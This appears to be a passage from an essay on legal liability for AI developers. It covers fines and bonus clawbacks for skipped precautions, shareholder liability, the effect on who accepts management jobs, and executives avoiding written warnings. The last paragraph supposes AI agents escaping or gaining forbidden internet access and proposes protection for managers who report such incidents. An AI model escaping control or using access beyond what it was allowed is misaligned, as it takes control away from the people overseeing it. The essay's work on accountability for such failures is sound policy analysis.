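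People fear ruin more than this average reflects. Most would pay well over $700,000 to avoid a 1% chance of losing everything, though perhaps not $20 million. Prison also frightens people with no money to lose. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1993 that the state may need to punish employees directly, because the worst a company can usually do is dismiss them.

A better approach is to punish dangerous decisions whether or not an accident follows. Suppose a chief executive earned a $20 million bonus by skipping a required precaution, and a regulator had a 50% chance of finding out. If the regulator could take back the bonus and fine her another $20 million, her expected penalty would be $20 million, equal to her gain. A senior-manager regime could do this if its fines were large enough. But this approach requires someone to specify the precautions in advance, which is possible for isolating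 a hacking test but not for research that nobody has done yet. To encourage that research, it is better to hold shareholders liable, because they can afford to pay more and can reward managers for supporting it.

### Who would take the job

Able people may refuse a job that could ruin them. In 1985, when directors' insurance was already becoming expensive and hard to find, Delaware's Supreme Court held a company's directors liable for approving its sale too hastily. The next year the state's legislators, clearly worried about losing able directors, let companies waive damages for directors' carelessness.

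AI companies can pay enough to attract managers despite some risk of personal liability. The greater worry is that the risk would deter the wrong people. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible would hardly notice the threat, and someone who has put her property in her husband's name could ignore it. The public should want careful managers who take the danger seriously, but they would be the first to decline. Limiting liability to, say, five years' pay would make the job acceptable to more of them and still cost a careless manager a great deal.

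### Hidden warnings

Fault-based liability already discourages staff from writing warnings down, and personal liability can make this worse. A chief executive might go to prison because of an email proving that she knew about a danger, so she may arrange never to receive it. Rules that depend on knowledge, including Delaware's rule on ignored warnings, give her a reason to do this. The *Park* doctrine gives her much less reason, because her authority is enough to convict her whether or not she read the email.

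Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly protect managers who quickly disclose an escaped agent, and reserve prison for those who conceal one. A manager would be safe from punishment if she reported her agents' forbidden internet access on the day she discovered it, but would risk prison if she deleted the logs, even if the agents had harmed nobody.
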